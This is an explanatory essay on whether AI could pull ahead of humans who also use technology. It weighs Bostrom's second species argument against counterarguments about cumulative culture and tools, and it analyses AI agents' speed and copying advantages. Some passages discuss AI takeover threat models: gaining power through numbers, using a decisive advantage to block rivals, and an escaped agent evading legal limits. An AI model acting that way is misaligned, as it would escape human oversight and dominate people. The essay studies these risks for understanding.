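# Whether AI can pull ahead of humans who also improve themselves with technology

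## The question and what is being compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does a lot of work that used to require a trained person, and it does more each year. Some philosophers and computer scientists expect this to continue until someone builds a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. They argue that such a system could use its superior thinking to develop better technology, and so gain a permanent advantage over humanity. Their critics answer that people will also improve themselves with technology. The two sides often compare different things, so an argument that settles one comparison can leave another unresolved.

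### The second species argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). In chapter 6, he argues that human brains have only a slightly larger set of faculties than the brains of other animals, yet this small difference let people pass on knowledge more efficiently and eventually develop spaceflight and hydrogen bombs. He reasons that anything with far more than human intelligence could therefore plausibly become extremely powerful. The fate of people would then depend more on the machine than on themselves, as the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas.

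AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, calls this the second species argument. In AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* (2024) it has four steps:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because they think and coordinate better.
2. So if another "species" turns up that is better than humans at these things, it will come to dominate humans in the same way.
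3. AI will in effect be such a species.
4. Therefore AI will dominate humans.

Even people who find this argument persuasive do not consider it a proof. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024) collects statements from several of them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the argument when he has room for only two sentences on AI risk, but grants that it is "very far from airtight logic". Another, the researcher Richard Ngo, adds the condition, missing from the four steps, that the AI systems do not want to obey. A very clever AI that does what people ask would be a tool of whoever runs it rather than a rival species.

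Most critics question the step from superior abilities to dominance. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not obviously dominated them, and that a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic. The computer scientist Ernest Davis makes a related objection in a review of Bostrom's book, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, a post for an online reading group. He notes that brains grew far more before humans appeared than in the final step to humans, and that the earlier growth brought no spectacular gain in power. Perhaps a supercomputer will be to a person what an elephant is to a mouse, more intelligent but not dominant. These examples show that intelligence alone does not bring dominance. They are weaker as a forecast, because an AI would have more than intelligence. It can read most of what people have written down, which is a large head start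 if human power comes mainly from shared knowledge.

The usual reply to the argument that AI can pull ahead is that humans use tools too, and AI will be one of them, and that technology spreads, so an invention that gives one party an edge seldom stays with that party for good.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people who have AI to help them are not less intelligent than the AI in any useful sense. Bostrom had made a related point in *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay that shares its title with his later book. He listed notepads, spreadsheets, scientific journals and peer review among the things that make people cleverer, individually or together, and recommended pursuing all such improvements vigorously. He also gave reasons why machines might pull ahead anyway,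 including that they can run faster and that each new copy starts with its predecessors' knowledge.

Bostrom's 2014 book takes human tools into account. As *Superintelligence 8* explains, Bostrom counts an ability such as hacking or technology research as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization, including its tools. But the way humans overtook other animals is poor evidence about a contest in which both sides have laboratories, because the other animals had hardly any tools and could not borrow ours.

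### Capability and power

Capability is what a system can do, and power is what it is in a position to do. The second step of the argument above moves from capability to power, and much of the dispute is about whether that move is justified.

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that it matters for the effects of AI in a way that intelligence does not. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they want to prevent capable systems from acquiring enough power to do catastrophic harm. They say that people who worry about superintelligence have largely given up on preventing this and hope instead to give powerful systems the right goals.

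Katja Grace gives a more everyday account of why greater capability need not bring greater power in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). How much a person can get done in a modern society depends heavily on whether they have a job, a salary, citizenship or people who listen to them. An AI system may have none of these. If its owners sell its work and keep the money, doing the work twice as well makes the owners richer but leaves the AI with about as much power as before.

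That is a fair description of AI as a product, but AI could still gain power. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk by the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, describes three ways this could happen. An AI might be so good at tasks that bring power, such as trading shares or spreading misinformation, that it gains power by doing them. Software is easy to copy, so there might soon be many capable systems, which could gain power through their numbers if they cooperated. Or people might hand over power because the systems are useful, as a military might hand over control of its drones. The second and third ways don't require superintelligence, which makes Grace's point less reassuring than it first looks. It depends on people continuing to withhold things from AI that they may have good commercial reasons to give it.

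### What AI can do in late 2026

AI agents are the systems that matter most for these questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses the term for an AI that can, with little or no human oversight, plan toward goals, work through tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings, such as by creating files or delegating to other agents.

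METR, a nonprofit that tests AI, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that at the start of the year, the leading model on METR's tests succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take an engineer about five hours. For a successor released two and a half months after that model, the figure was about twelve hours. The uncertainty range was 5 to 66 hours, partly because the tests included few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models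 remain weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

### Four comparisons and one drug

Developing a new medicine, for example, can cost up to $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). AI can help find a target in the body, design a molecule that acts on it and predict how the molecule will behave. The drug must then go through trials. *AI drug pipeline tracker* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) gives the usual durations as several months for phase 1, which checks safety and dose in 20 to 100 people; several months to two years for phase 2; and one to four years for phase 3, which can involve 3,000 patients. If "several months" means about half a year, the trials alone take between two and six and a half years, however quickly the molecule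 is designed.

An AI would easily outperform an unaided human, meaning a person without tools, written records or computers. To find a medicine, for example, such a person could at most try out plants on the sick. But an ordinary chemist with a library and a laboratory would outperform that person just as easily, so the comparison mostly measures the value of tools and records and shows very little about AI in particular.

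A tool-assisted human is a much stronger opponent, because this person uses whatever technology exists at the time, including AI that does as it is asked, and so gets better as AI gets better. In Grace's example, an AI agent that made art would easily outpace an artist from 2015, but it might have almost no speed advantage over someone using image generators in late 2022. A chemist whose software proposes molecules and predicts their behavior is in the same position. How far an agent could outpace that chemist depends on whether each of the agent's abilities also exists as a tool. Grace allows that some might not, for instance if nobody can train a sufficiently capable system without an agent emerging.

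In a human–AI team, people and AI systems do one task together and people make some of the decisions. The team already has good AI, so the question is whether the people's decisions improve the result or just slow the work down. In chess, those decisions add almost nothing, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. They expect few real-world tasks to be like that. Drug development seems to include both kinds of work. Sifting a vast number of candidate molecules may well resemble chess. But deciding which disease deserves funding, or how much nausea a patient should put up with, can't be scored automatically, and METR found models weaker on work of that sort.

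An AI working alone can barely compete at the trial stage, because somebody must recruit patients, dose them and wait. Narayanan and Kapoor give drug testing as an example of a hard limit on how fast AI can add to knowledge, given the burden that experiments on people place on a society. I think the limit is real, but it has two sources. Part of the wait is required by law, which binds a company that wants to sell the drug but might not bind an AI agent that had escaped human control. The rest is due to biology, because even the escaped agent would need some way to find out what its molecule does in a body.

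The record so far fits this picture. Bilodeau reports that the few AI-discovered drugs to reach trials have tended to do better than traditional ones in phase 1, though this advantage may not last into later phases. By AIAIAI.FYI's count, the US Food and Drug Administration had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI as of October 2026. The closest candidate, zasocitinib, awaits a decision in early 2027, and people dispute whether it counts as an AI drug, since its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. All of these drugs come from companies with many chemists, so they are evidence about what human–AI teams can do, not what an AI would do alone.

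The remaining comparison is between one human group with AI and everyone else, so there are people on both sides. Suppose a company has the best AI for drug design, its rivals have last year's, and all of the AI is perfectly obedient. The company might find ten drugs while each rival finds one. The rivals would fall behind whether or not the company's AI is cleverer than its own chemists.

They can recover some of it through technological diffusion, the spread of a technology from those who first have it to others by trade, copying, theft or rediscovery. (Narayanan and Kapoor use "diffusion" slightly differently, to mean the social process by which more people and firms adopt a technology.) A rival might study the finished drug and make a variant. Or it might get a comparable AI, which is easiest if somebody releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run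 and modify.

Conclusions about this last contest do not automatically apply to the others. One counterargument that AI Impacts lists against the second species argument is that powerful countries have controlled weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonized countries eventually regained their independence. Those countries were groups of humans, who had the same kind of brain and could learn to use each other's inventions. The argument is therefore relevant to a company or state that gets ahead with AI. To apply it to a contest between AI and people, one would also need to show that people can understand and use what the AI invents. Conversely, even if people with AI tools could match any AI agent, a country without those tools could still fall behind.

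### Temporary and lasting leads

A company can stay ahead of its rivals even if they eventually match each of its inventions. If it brings out a drug five years before anyone else can make it, its lead in that drug lasts five years, but by then it may have a newer drug that rivals will need another five years to match. People who say that technology always spreads are usually talking about particular inventions, while people who fear a permanent edge are usually talking about whoever keeps producing them, so both can be right about the same company.

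Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. No drug would give anyone such a lead, and weapons are a more obvious way to get one. The definition specifies how large the lead must be, but not how long it must last. A lead that would otherwise have closed in two years could still be decisive if its holder used that time to stop everyone else from catching up.

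## How tools and shared knowledge made humans powerful

Many people who doubt that AI will pull ahead think the second species argument is wrong about human history because it attributes human power to human brains. They argue that brains have hardly changed while human power has grown enormously, because people built up knowledge and tools that no single brain could have produced. If so, biology sets no fixed limit on what people can do, and an AI that is cleverer than any one person may still fall far short of what humanity can do together.

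### How knowledge builds up

Humans became powerful through cumulative culture, in which people copy and improve what others found, so knowledge and tools build up over generations. Much of the research on it comes from Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, and Michael Muthukrishna, a behavioral scientist at the London School of Economics.

Shared knowledge begins with copying. Children learn to make fire or cook roots by watching people who can, rather than working it out for themselves, and they prefer to copy those who are good at it. They often don't know why a method works, and sometimes it is safer not to experiment. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (2020) gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. People make it edible by leaching and toasting it at length. Amounts of cyanide too small to taste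 still do serious harm over the years, so a cook who tried stopping once the bitterness had gone could slowly poison the family.

Copying by itself would only preserve what people already knew. *Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) traces new ideas mainly to luck, small improvements and new combinations of old ideas. Charles Goodyear learned how to harden rubber when some of it touched a hot stove. At least 22 people had made incandescent lightbulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan, who usually get the credit. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus and traveling widely among islands. When the knowledge behind a new idea is already circulating, someone will probably put it together.

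The knowledge must also outlive the people who have it, and a small group can lose what it once knew. *Introducing the North Water* describes how the Inughuit of northwestern Greenland no longer had kayaks, bows or fishing spears when outsiders came upon them in 1817. A visitor in the 1850s counted only 140 people in the region. Later, about 16 migrants from Baffin Island taught them to build kayaks, shoot reindeer with bows and spear the salmon that were already in their streams. The Inughuit regained these skills through renewed contact with people who had them, not by becoming more intelligent.

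A model that Henrich published in 2004 shows why numbers matter so much. Every learner copies the most skilled person available, and most do it badly. Call the average shortfall α. Learners also vary, and β measures how widely, so now and then one of them surpasses the teacher and becomes the person whom the next generation copies. With the probability distribution that Henrich chose, the best of N learners beats the average learner by β ln N on average, where ln is the natural logarithm. Skill therefore rises from one generation to the next only if

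β ln N > α

If the average shortfall is five times β, the group needs about 150 learners to make progress, and a smaller group gradually forgets. If better teaching halves the shortfall, 13 learners are enough. Writing, schools and printing all reduce the shortfall.

Human skulls probably stopped getting bigger at least 200,000 years ago, perhaps because larger heads made birth too dangerous, but the amount worth knowing kept growing until it was too much for one person. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, suggest that groups coped by dividing the knowledge among specialists, such as healers and makers of arrows or skin boats. Today people understand only part of how most things around them work, and *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (2022) notes that they don't realize this.

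Shared knowledge also makes individuals better at thinking. Many societies traditionally counted "one, two, three, many". A child who has learned fractions and decimals at school can solve problems that would have seemed impossible to the smartest people in earlier societies.

### How far the evidence goes

Some of the best evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues had people learn to tie climbing knots, or to reproduce a complicated picture with photo-editing software, and then teach the skill to a new "generation" of participants. Some participants had more teachers than others, and both groups included naturally gifted people. By the last generation, Henrich and Muthukrishna report, the worst participant with more teachers did better than the best participant with fewer. When the researchers began with a generation of experts instead,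 skill fell faster and further among participants with fewer teachers. Because each task had a known target, the experiments are better evidence about keeping and spreading a skill than about inventing something new.

Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that people invent more when they are connected to more people. On the islands of Oceania, larger and better-connected populations had more tools and more complex ones. In American counties, the number of patents per person doubled in the two decades after the railroad arrived, though railroad companies may have preferred places that were already doing well. A cleaner test comes from 1924, when the United States restricted immigration from eastern and southern Europe. Patenting then dropped by two-thirds in the 36 fields to which eastern Europeans had contributed. Native-born Americans themselves patented 62% less, with the same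 brains as before but less contact with people who had different ideas.

Too much contact between people can also hurt innovation, because everyone may settle on the same early solution. Over a third of the cars manufactured in the United States in 1900 were electric. Then Henry Ford's Model T beat them on price and range, and hardly anybody worked on improving electric cars for a century.

Muthukrishna slightly overstated the case in LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016) by saying that for an innovator "it's better to be social rather than smart". In Muthukrishna and Henrich's own simulations, cumulative culture is more likely to take off among animals that are already good at learning by themselves. Other researchers also want to give the individual more weight. *Not by transmission alone* (2021) stresses that somebody has to invent the variants from which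 others choose, and *Beyond social learning* (2021) argues that the emphasis on learning from others has distracted scholars from other mechanisms.

Some other animals also build on each other's knowledge. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* (Whiten, Biro and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with pairs of homing pigeons. Researchers repeatedly swapped the more experienced bird for a novice, and the routes home still became more direct. So a good brain and some shared learning are both fairly common in nature, but people stand out for how much knowledge they have accumulated.

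### Tools as part of the mind

In their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that some tools are literally part of their user's mind.

Clark and Chalmers use the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps, as one example. Turning a shape by 90 degrees in one's head takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Turning it on the screen by pressing a button takes about 300, and players often do this only to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant turned the shape equally fast, most people would call that thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull. They conclude that if something in the world does a job that would count as thinking inside the head, it is part of the thinking.

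Clark and Chalmers extend this to beliefs with the story of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. Inga, whose memory is fine, recalls that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto looks up the address in his notebook and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it. Popple (2026), in *The Write Kind of Memory*, objects that the two cases are less alike than they look, because human memory reconstructs the past and helps regulate what a person accepts as knowledge, while a notebook only holds what Otto wrote.

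The dispute about AI does not depend on whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind, since he reaches the museum either way. But it does matter that Clark and Chalmers count a tool as part of the mind only if it is reliably there when the person needs it and the person can trust it. A notebook easily meets this condition. An AI service that a company can alter or withdraw might not, and an AI agent with its own aims would hardly be part of its user.

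### What biology still limits

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the argument to AI in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, writing that human ability "is not constrained by biology". Modern people have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but different knowledge and tools, and AI is one more of those tools. Since people can now alter the planet's climate, they are in a sense already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology. Narayanan and Kapoor think that comparing intelligence leaves out this growth in power.

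The writer Scott Alexander, who coauthored the superintelligence scenario *AI 2027*, objected that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where being as good as possible at forecasting contests brought no benefit. He argued that it would be strange if people had reached the limit of what any mind could do. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that this brings back the biological idea of ability that they reject. People forecast elections with polls and training that did not exist on the savanna, and progress in AI can improve human performance as well as machine performance.

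That is a good answer to anyone who treats human ability as fixed, but tools do not remove every biological limit. A person with excellent tools still reads slowly, forgets much of what they read and dies within a few decades. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people are slow but think this seldom matters, because people can build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts of a job and keep control of the whole, as they do in nuclear reactors. This works where people can separate the fast part from the rest, but it is less clear that they can when the slow part is understanding a new field of science.

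### One mind against a society

Katja Grace uses the same history to question how much a single clever AI could achieve. In her list of counterarguments for AI Impacts, she imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius, and Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture and electronics. Much of what Bob enjoys probably came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them. Bob can also coordinate with strangers through banks and instant messages, while Alice had at most an occasional meeting of several tribes.

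An AI that was only as clever as a person, and had no access to the tools and knowledge humans have accumulated, would achieve almost nothing. In Grace's words, it might manage "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". Access would help a great deal, but somebody twice as clever as everyone else still can't buy a phone twice as good. They can earn more and buy a larger share of what society already makes. That advantage seems modest among people. By Grace's rough figures, somebody with an IQ of 130 earns $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than somebody of average IQ. An AI might be much further ahead than that.

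Her other example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It took about a hundred thousand people several years, and the arrival of John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his intelligence, did not make the remaining work quick. Grace says that expecting an entity somewhat smarter than one person to produce better weapons than such a project is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

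The number is a count of people, however, and does not measure how much thinking the bomb required. Grace also allows that on some tasks a society is no better than its best member. If several people can solve mathematics problems of difficulty nine but nobody can solve a ten, then humanity as a whole can't either, and the first AI that can has overtaken everyone at once. A weapons project can use a hundred thousand people because they can split up the work, but adding people may help very little with a problem that depends on one person's insight.

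In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Ernest Davis (2014) also thinks that Bostrom expects too much from intelligence. He objects that Bostrom writes equations for intelligence as if it were a single number, although nobody has a useful measure of it across animals. Without that simplification, the case for a rapid rise from human to superhuman intelligence is weaker. Davis also sees no reason to assume that a superintelligence could outsmart eight billion people working together. He doesn't think extra speed makes a machine more capable, since a machine that is ten times slower can do all the same things given ten times as long.

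*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, replies that Bostrom offers the equations only as illustrations and never claims that an AI would be all-powerful. An AI would need only the kind of advantage that people have over chimpanzees. Bostrom is worried precisely about AI saving time, because AI scientists who thought a million times faster than people could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. The reply concedes that if a discovery required a huge new particle accelerator, the resources needed to build it might matter more than the speed of thought.

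Davis objects to Bostrom's argument that brains grew for a long time with little effect on power. Cumulative culture helps explain why, since a large brain achieves little if each generation has to start almost from nothing. This weakens Bostrom's analogy, because it means that people did not overtake other animals just by being somewhat cleverer. But it is much less reassuring about AI, which does not start from nothing.

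### What an AI would have to match

If human power comes from society, then an AI has to be compared with a society. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, argues that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. In a talk reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he gave corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples, because they all have capabilities that individuals lack. An AI could outperform every individual expert without outperforming any of these. Bostrom's test for a superpower is already similar, since it compares an AI with the rest of civilization. The argument from culture is therefore a stronger objection to the short version of the second species argument than to Bostrom's book.

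It also doesn't show that the standard is out of reach. Alice had no access to Bob's inheritance, but companies train AI on much of what people have written down. Grace's best guess is that AI systems would easily do better than people at extracting information from humanity's store of knowledge and at coordinating, which might put them in an even stronger position than a comparison of individual intelligence suggests. People had to divide their knowledge among specialists because no brain could hold it all, and much gets lost whenever one person teaches another. Software can hold medicine, law and engineering together and can be copied exactly, although many copies of one AI might share the same blind spots.

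The Manhattan Project comparison has the same limit. Grace applies it to one AI or a few, and accepts that a set of AI systems more capable than a large number of people could make great progress. She doubts that moderately superhuman systems would build up a private store of technology, just as a household today has little reason to recreate the economy when it can sell its labor and buy what it needs. If the systems sell their work, everyone else can use what they discover. This argument depends on the systems' incentive to trade, which weakens as they become capable enough to do without it.

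To draw on a society's power, an AI would also need some standing in it. Grace mentions money, allies and evident trustworthiness, as well as the jobs and legal rights discussed earlier. People may deny these to AI systems, with some reason, since they can't reliably tell what the systems value. But an AI can use the standing of those it works for. If it negotiates for a large company, it can draw on the company's money and reputation, whatever its own legal status.

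Some of humanity's knowledge is harder to acquire because nobody has written it down. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe tacit knowledge as skill that people can learn only through apprenticeship, practice and contact with experts. They cite research finding that countries cannot enter a new industry unless they already have certain related ones, apparently because manuals don't contain the necessary know-how. Narayanan and Kapoor add that organizations leave much of their knowledge unwritten, so AI may have to learn separately in each sector, and for complex tasks perhaps in each organization.

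An experiment in *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (2015) shows on a small scale why it is difficult to reproduce a technology from partial information. Players who could see which resources others had combined to make an item reproduced it easily, while those who saw only some of the combinations had to work out the rest themselves. An AI that has read about a chip factory but never worked in one similarly has to work out what the written accounts leave out.

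Grace thinks AI systems could probably pick up tacit knowledge as people do, by taking part, if people gave them the same opportunities. They might not need to learn all of it. Someone who buys a factory benefits from its builders' know-how without learning it, and an AI in charge of a factory would benefit in the same way. Tacit knowledge therefore seems more likely to delay an AI than to stop it, and the delay would probably be longest for an AI that people kept out of their workplaces.

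## What software can do that a person with tools cannot

An AI system can draw on human knowledge, and people can use the AI system, so if nothing else mattered, each new ability would soon reach both and they might stay level indefinitely. People who expect AI to pull ahead think that some of its advantages come from being software, and that a person can't gain these by using tools. Chapter 3 of Bostrom's 2014 book lists ten of them, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list. Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) covers much the same ground in more detail. Bostrom and Sotala wrote before today's AI existed and also had in mind "uploads", human minds transferred to a computer, so not everything they describe fits current systems.

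### Thinking faster

Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the microprocessor in Bostrom's comparison runs at 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. The brain compensates by using enormous numbers of neurons at once, so an AI doesn't necessarily think ten million times faster than a person. But slow neurons do make brains bad at long chains of steps. Bostrom estimates that anything a brain does in under a second takes at most about a hundred sequential steps.

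The speed gap is much smaller on real work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and AI agents on the same tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents finished 88.3% faster, which presumably means in about an eighth of the time, and cost 90.4 to 96.2% less. But their work was worse, and they often made up data that hid the flaws. Agents have become much better since then, but a factor of eight is still a more realistic estimate of their speed advantage than a factor of ten million.

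Sotala points out that a mind running just 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month every year. People can work longer hours only until they get tired, so they usually speed up a job by bringing in more people, which helps less than it seems to. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group as *Superintelligence 8*, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Somebody who ran at ten times the normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would be only a bit quicker than one. Organizations are also often slower than their members. A shop assistant can react to a thief as fast as anyone, but the company may take months to work out a new policy on theft.

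### Copying workers and what they know

A copy of an AI has all of the original's skills as soon as it starts, and costs only the hardware needed to run it. A human worker takes nine months to be born and then two or even three decades to become productive, starting with none of what their parents learned. By the figures Sotala cites, raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years.

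Hiring a specialist is faster than training one, but it only moves a trained person from one employer to another. If ten companies suddenly want the same rare specialist, nine of them have to wait for universities to train more.

Copies might also work together better than people do. Sotala draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who showed that large groups of self-interested people struggle to achieve even goals they all share, because each member can leave the work to the others. Companies use managers, contracts and meetings to deal with this. A "copy clan", Bostrom's name for a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, would not need them. But identical programs do not always have a common goal, and two copies can be rivals if each pursues only its own score.

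Copies could also share what they learn after they start work. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program that synchronize their databases, so that every copy knows what any of them learned in the previous hour. When people share knowledge, somebody has to put it into words, everybody else has to read or listen at human speed, and some of them will misunderstand. Bostrom accepts that direct transfer would require a standard format for memories and would not work between just any two AIs. Many agents now send each other text, which is closer to office email, although they can write and read it much faster than office workers.

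### Changing and enlarging the mind

Software is also easier to change than a brain. Sotala describes how a digital mind could make thousands of copies of itself, alter each one slightly, test them all and delete the ones that got worse. Education is the closest thing people have, but it takes years and doesn't change the brain's basic design.

Better software can bring very large gains. Sotala cites a production-planning test problem on which performance improved 43 million times between 1988 and 2003, with a factor of about 1,000 coming from better hardware and about 43,000 from better algorithms. Intelligence may not improve as readily as a planning program. A current AI model consists of billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can read off which of them to change to make it cleverer. A model trying to improve itself would probably have to do what its developers do, which is to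 alter the design or the training and then train again, and that takes a lot of computing. Sotala says that most of the advantages of digital minds depend on how easy the minds are to understand and modify. An AI that modified itself would also risk ending up with different goals, or becoming worse at pursuing the ones it had.

Adding hardware can also make an AI larger. The skull limits the human brain to somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons, and people can hold only four or five items in mind at once. Even without the skull, slow nerve signals would limit the brain's size. Bostrom calculates that if any two parts of a brain had to exchange signals within 10 milliseconds, a biological brain could be no larger than about 0.11 cubic meters, while an electronic one could be the size of a dwarf planet.

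Humans get the equivalent of a bigger brain by forming organizations. Glen Weyl and others think organizations already outperform individuals, and some who share this view expect AI to strengthen organizations without changing anything fundamental. Sotala replies that organizations become less efficient as they grow, and that small groups within them often use them for their own purposes.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

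In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI used most of these advantages on a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and are used to design aircraft and predict the weather. For about 90 years nobody knew whether, according to the equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed at some point within a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's agents proved that a fluid starting at rest can reach infinite speed in this way if a smooth outside force acts on it.

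OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how AI agents found the proof. On September 1, staff heard a rumor that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. They set groups of agents to work on all the open ones, along with some easier questions. One of these was whether a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction, can reach infinite speed without any outside force. Nearly 100 agents showed that it can after about 50 hours of work. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution to build on. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. When a further-trained version of the model became available partway through, staff switched the agents to it, which gave them all the extra training without stopping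 their work. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 agent-hours. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to put in as many hours.

This count is rough because agents joined during the run. If the group reached its full size only after the 50-hour result, it worked at that size for at most 38 hours, which would make about 190 working years. The count also leaves out agents in other groups, whose ideas the winning group received.

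More importantly, 440 years of work by many agents do not produce what one mathematician could produce in 440 years. Many of the agents must have tried the same things. They may also have missed the same things, because copies of one model tend to share its blind spots, whereas 10,000 mathematicians would have had different teachers and different habits. And some steps have to wait for others. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering that Sotala uses, shows how much this matters. If a job contains a fraction *f* that *n* workers can divide among themselves, and they have to do the rest in sequence, then together they are faster than one worker by a factor of

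1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

If the agents could divide up 99% of the work on the proof, ten thousand of them would be only about 99 times as fast as one. A single agent could then have done the same work in about 8,700 hours, or a little over four working years. If they could divide up only 90%, ten thousand agents would be about ten times as fast as one, and a single agent would need about five months. Nobody has measured what fraction of the work on this proof could be divided up, and extra agents can also explore a problem more thoroughly instead of finishing it sooner. But if even a small part of the work has to be done in sequence, 440 years is a large overestimate.

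In other ways, the figure may be too low. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments language models write in, while working on Navier–Stokes. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is nearly 100 billion words, or about 110,000 per agent per hour. A person talking nonstop says about 9,000 words an hour and would need more than 5,000 working years to reach that total. Much of the agents' text was probably false starts, but human research includes those too. A human project of this size would also require finding and training 10,000 specialists first.

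A small team of people was working on similar problems at the time with the help of language models. According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic began about a year earlier and made slow progress until August 15. They then showed that a fluid without friction can reach infinite speed when an outside force acts on it. OpenAI's agents took about 50 hours for the version without a force, but they had a newer model, so the comparison is uneven.

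OpenAI's agents also had a lot of human help. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that both teams relied heavily on a method from two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. By 2023 the pair had shown that a fluid without friction can reach infinite speed under a messy force. The remaining step was to show this for a smooth force. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI had also benefited from work that Buckmaster and Alpöge did using its products. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw that work before its release, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of its products helped improve its models.

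Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the run's computing cost at several million dollars. If it was $5 million, each of the 440 working years cost about $11,000, much less than a mathematician's annual salary.

### Whether speed matters

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call limits on speed "irrelevant in most areas", because most work does not require fast reactions or long calculations at high speed. They argue that in many tasks, such as forecasting elections, chance limits how well anyone can do, and people are already close to that limit.

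They are right about reactions, because solving a problem that had been open for 90 years did not take quick reflexes. Speed gave OpenAI a large amount of thinking in less than four days, which can be valuable even in a job where no single step is urgent.

In research, speed is most valuable where thinking is nearly all of the work, as in mathematics, and less so where people have to wait for experiments. It can also decide who gets a result first, because a competitor who can do years of work in a few days can turn a rumor into a result before the people with the original idea have finished writing it up. Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned to spend longer on a more elegant write-up, but felt they had to announce early after word of their progress reached OpenAI. OpenAI announced its own result 12 hours after they did, having started work only a week earlier because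 of a rumor.

In software, as in mathematics, an agent can check its work at once, in this case by running the program. But Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a surprisingly large part of developing software is specifying exactly what it should do, and its future users can't do that any faster because an agent is waiting. Speed matters more when somebody is attacking the program. If the attacker can find a flaw in an hour, a week is too long for the defender to take to fix it.

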